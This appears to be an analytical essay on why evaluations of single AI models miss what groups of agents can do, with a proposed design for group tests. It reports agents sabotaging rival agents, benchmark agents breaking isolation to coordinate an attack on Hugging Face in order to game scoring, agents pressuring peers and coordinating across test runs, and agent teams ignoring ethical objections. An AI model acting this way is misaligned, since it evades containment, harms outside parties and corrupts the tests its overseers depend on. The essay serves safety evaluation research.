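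Agents that make similar choices can also overload the resources they share. In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity, and each tried to get ahead by sending requests more often. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

The agents in these tests had compatible goals, but Anthropic also tested agents whose goals conflicted. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested began to sabotage their rivals' work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

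### From two million agents to 10,000

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested the largest population by far, the more than two million agents on the social network MoltBook. They posted 2,158 very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.19% of them received at least one comment with the right answer. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

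This mostly measures whether anyone replied, since 98.4% of the posts got no comments. On the 35 questions that got comments, commenters found four right answers, while the two models found five and seven. Judged as a whole, the threads reached the right answer only three times, so discussion did not help either.

Li and colleagues also posted simple arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no response, but 11 of the 12 attempts to solve one were correct. The agents could combine each other's facts when they tried, but they had no shared task and no reason to answer a stranger's post.

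OpenAI gave its agents a task and a way to work on it together, and in September 2026 they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

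People at OpenAI did much of the organizing. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and encouraged a variety of approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to other groups. They also moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes when it began to look promising.

A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens, so it would not be a practical alternative at this scale. Since a computer can check a proof, the more useful comparison is with pass@n for independent agents that use the same model and the same total tokens. OpenAI's account includes no such run, and none with fewer agents and the same token total.

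The closest thing to a smaller run is the work on the Euler equations, a related problem without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. But the problem was different, and OpenAI gave its solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The agents also used a new model that was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched to a further trained version of it during the effort. The proof shows what the whole system could do, but not how much of that came from the agents working together.

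## What tests of single models miss

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs mostly by testing it alone. They run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, and publish the results in a system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". These evaluations check whether a model crosses certain danger thresholds. For example, a model crosses the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.

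Let C(*n*, *b*) be the best result that *n* copies of a model can achieve with a total of *b* tokens. A test of one agent with a budget of *b*₀ measures at most C(1, *b*₀). The deployment is safe only if C(*n*, *b*) stays below the threshold for every number of agents and every budget a user could afford. A low C(1, *b*₀) is evidence of this only if more agents and more tokens would improve the result little.

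Evaluators often reason from the weaknesses of one agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model below the threshold for new weapons partly because it still had several weaknesses that had ruled out an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. But if agents can catch each other's mistakes, a group need not share its members' weaknesses. The independent evaluator METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks and judged that it probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do, even alone.

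A group could cross a threshold that none of its members crosses alone, because it can hold more information than one agent can read, divide the work into roles, and outlast its members if they leave their results for others. A member can also give up its own task to help the rest. All four factors played a part in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research,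 spent six days at OpenAI.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They looked for ways to cheat, came across one another and set up a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the benchmark scored their work.

The board made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others, including agents that started days later. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often delegated parts to others. When the investigators traced 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that led back to this coordinator.

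Some members also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Certain agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The group could continue after some members' runs ended, but activity on the attack fell sharply once many had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is plausible because progress often depended on members that were willing to risk their own tasks. If an agent uses up its one attempt on an experiment, only other members can act on the result, however many tokens the agent has.

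Still, the investigators had no controlled comparison. They could not give one agent the same job and the group's whole budget, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. Some of the group's most ambitious projects also never worked during the study period.

The investigators relied largely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues warn that the group may have been less impressive and less well coordinated than reported, and the judgement about milestones depends on these qualities. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

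The incident also suggests that agents in tests of single models may not be working alone. Anderson describes a similar case, in which the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. If agents share what they learn this way, their scores no longer measure what one agent can do, and they can't serve as a baseline of independent agents.

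### Well-behaved models in badly behaved groups

Developers also test whether a model behaves well, but a group of well-behaved agents may still behave badly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 12 business tasks. In ten of them, based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, a team of AI consultants had to write a proposal for a client whose request invited misconduct, such as profiting from predatory loans. In the other two, an AI software team built a news recommender or a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

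The groups had managers, specialists and junior staff, all played by the same model. The single consultant received a list of these roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them. Other language models then graded each proposal on business value and ethics, basing the ethics score on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. On the consulting tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals earned very high ethics scores, but it was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also gave single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 74 proposals, with one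 rater for each.

Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts. The first is that splitting up a task narrows what each agent thinks about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only searched the web or projected revenue usually did not. An agent working alone saw the whole request and always considered the ethics.

Second, warnings did not get through. Agents working on their own part of a proposal ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to those colleagues. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

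When a group of agents built a news recommender, one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that put likely misinformation first. As a result, 88% of the top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Both exceeded the 5% limit in the instructions, but the group's result looks more like a failure of coordination than a decision to behave badly.

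The higher business scores are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues do not report giving groups and single agents equal token budgets, and mention only that single coding agents had more iterations. Some of the groups' advantage may therefore come from extra computing. The grading instructions for the consulting tasks also penalized proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so a group could score higher just by objecting less. For these reasons, the study is weaker evidence of the groups' abilities than of what they are willing to do.

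The ethics gap also depends on the model. Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but the two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed little or none. GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores when it worked alone. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 gives the most interesting comparison:

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
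| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. Better training of the single model nearly closed the gap on the first two kinds of task. On the news recommender, the newer model behaved better both alone and in groups, but the gap between the two settings did not shrink. You could not have told these cases apart by testing the model alone.

### What developers test now

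Anderson looked for group tests in system cards in August 2026 and found almost none. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Anderson slightly undercounts earlier work. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a November 2025 test in which Opus 4.5 directed other agents in a search task. Opus 4.5 scored about 12 points higher with helpers running Haiku, a cheaper model, than it did alone.

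Anthropic tested Opus 5 more extensively, comparing a single agent with teams of five or ten equals and with a lead agent that could create any number of helpers. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. It was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens.

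Each member of the team could use up to one million tokens, so a team of ten had the same total limit as that single agent. The team and the single agent may still have used different amounts, and costs rose with the number of agents. Anthropic presents the result as a trade-off in which groups reach a given score sooner but cost more.

In the second benchmark, ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. A team of five passed 60% of the hidden tests in less than half the time a single agent took, but again used more tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports group results only for ProgramBench. The team was twice as fast as a single agent, which confirms the earlier finding.

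Both cards report these results in the chapter on general capabilities. Their chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research have no sections on groups, though individual tests in those chapters could still let an agent use helpers. So Anthropic has measured whether groups are better at searching the web and writing code, but has not reported comparable measurements for the dangers its thresholds describe. By Anderson's count, other developers had published nothing beyond Vending-Bench Arena.

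### The case for stronger tests of single models

A developer could reply that separate group tests are unnecessary. If a single agent with a very large budget does about as well as a group, then C(1, *b*) is close to C(*n*, *b*), and the developer can test one agent and raise *b* until the score stops improving. Letting that agent create helpers would also cover many of the benefits of dividing work.

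Much of the evidence supports this. Single agents mostly performed about as well as groups in Tran and Kiela's comparisons, on HiddenBench once they had all the facts, and on some of Kim and colleagues' tasks. Anthropic's vulnerability search showed no clear gain per token on the code that both methods covered, and the gain on BrowseComp was small.

Developers also have evidence besides these tests. Anthropic uses trials of how much a model helps people, as well as assessments by outside experts. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, based partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. If a company's staff already work with groups of agents, their experience reflects what those groups can do.

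A single agent is a poor substitute for a group when time matters, since it would need decades to write as much as OpenAI's group did on Navier–Stokes. Anderson argues that working in parallel also lets an attacker do more before defenders respond. Current models rarely connect findings from different fields unless prompted, and a message from another agent could prompt them. Anthropic's result on separate vulnerabilities may therefore understate the value of coordination in a real attack, where agents have to combine several findings.

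A test of one developer's model also misses what other models could add. In the pair that completed the harmful task in Jones and colleagues' study, one model had the skill and the other was willing to help. Giving either model more tokens would not necessarily have supplied what it lacked.

The Hugging Face incident also counts against the reply, but less clearly. Even in a longer run, a single agent could not have learned from an attempt that ended its own task. An agent with helpers to spare could have, so a good test with helpers might have caught this ability. That test would have been less likely to show that agents with separate tasks would find each other, accept assignments from an unfamiliar agent and join an attack. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training agents to work as helpers made them more inclined to defer to others. If so, training that makes planned groups more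 useful could also make unplanned groups more likely to form.

Testing an agent with a larger budget and helpers would clearly be better than testing one agent on a small budget. But once the helpers can exchange messages, the developer is testing a group and needs to find out what the communication adds.

### How to test a group

A sound test would give tasks relevant to a danger threshold to groups of several sizes, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents. If the score levels off at a small size, the developer has some reason to think larger groups would not do much better. If it is still rising at 100, the evaluator has not found a limit. The evaluator should record tokens and time as well as scores, because a group that does no better per token than a single agent may still be much faster.

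The evaluator also needs several comparisons to tell where a gain comes from:

| Compare the group with | To find out |
|---|---|
| Independent agents with the same total tokens | whether communication helps more than extra attempts |
| One long-running agent with the same tokens and all the information | whether one agent could do the task given enough time |
| One agent that directs helpers | whether agents working as equals add anything to delegation |
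| A group that mixes different models | whether another model supplies a missing skill or agrees to a step that the first refuses |

The first two rows need care. The evaluator should check the independent agents' transcripts for signs of contact, because these agents are the baseline of the equal-budget ladder. The long-running agent should be able to open every document that any group member can open, and its action limit should be high enough for it to use its token budget. Otherwise, it could fail for the same reason as the single agent on DocSweep.

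The evaluator should also test willingness separately from ability. To measure ability, it can use versions of the models with fewer safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a group could do. It should then repeat the test with the models as released, because Shen and colleagues' results suggest that dividing a task can make a model less likely to refuse it.

Hammond and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that experiments with many copies of a model are very expensive. If each agent may use up to a million tokens and each of the five group sizes attempts 50 tasks ten times, the groups could use up to 72 billion tokens. Adding independent agents and a long-running agent on the same budgets brings the total to about 216 billion, well above the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. An evaluator could save money by testing large groups only where small ones show a gain, but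 would miss abilities that appear only with hundreds of agents.

Groups are also hard to test realistically. A simple simulation may leave out the tools, obstacles and strangers that shape a group in practice. But agents are harder to contain in a more realistic environment, as OpenAI found when agents in a benchmark attacked a real company. Groups are even harder to contain, since every member can look for a way out and tell the others.

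Even a well-funded developer can't reproduce every group its model might join. It can include other companies' public models in its tests, but it has no access to those companies' and their customers' deployed agents, which have their own instructions, tools and private data.
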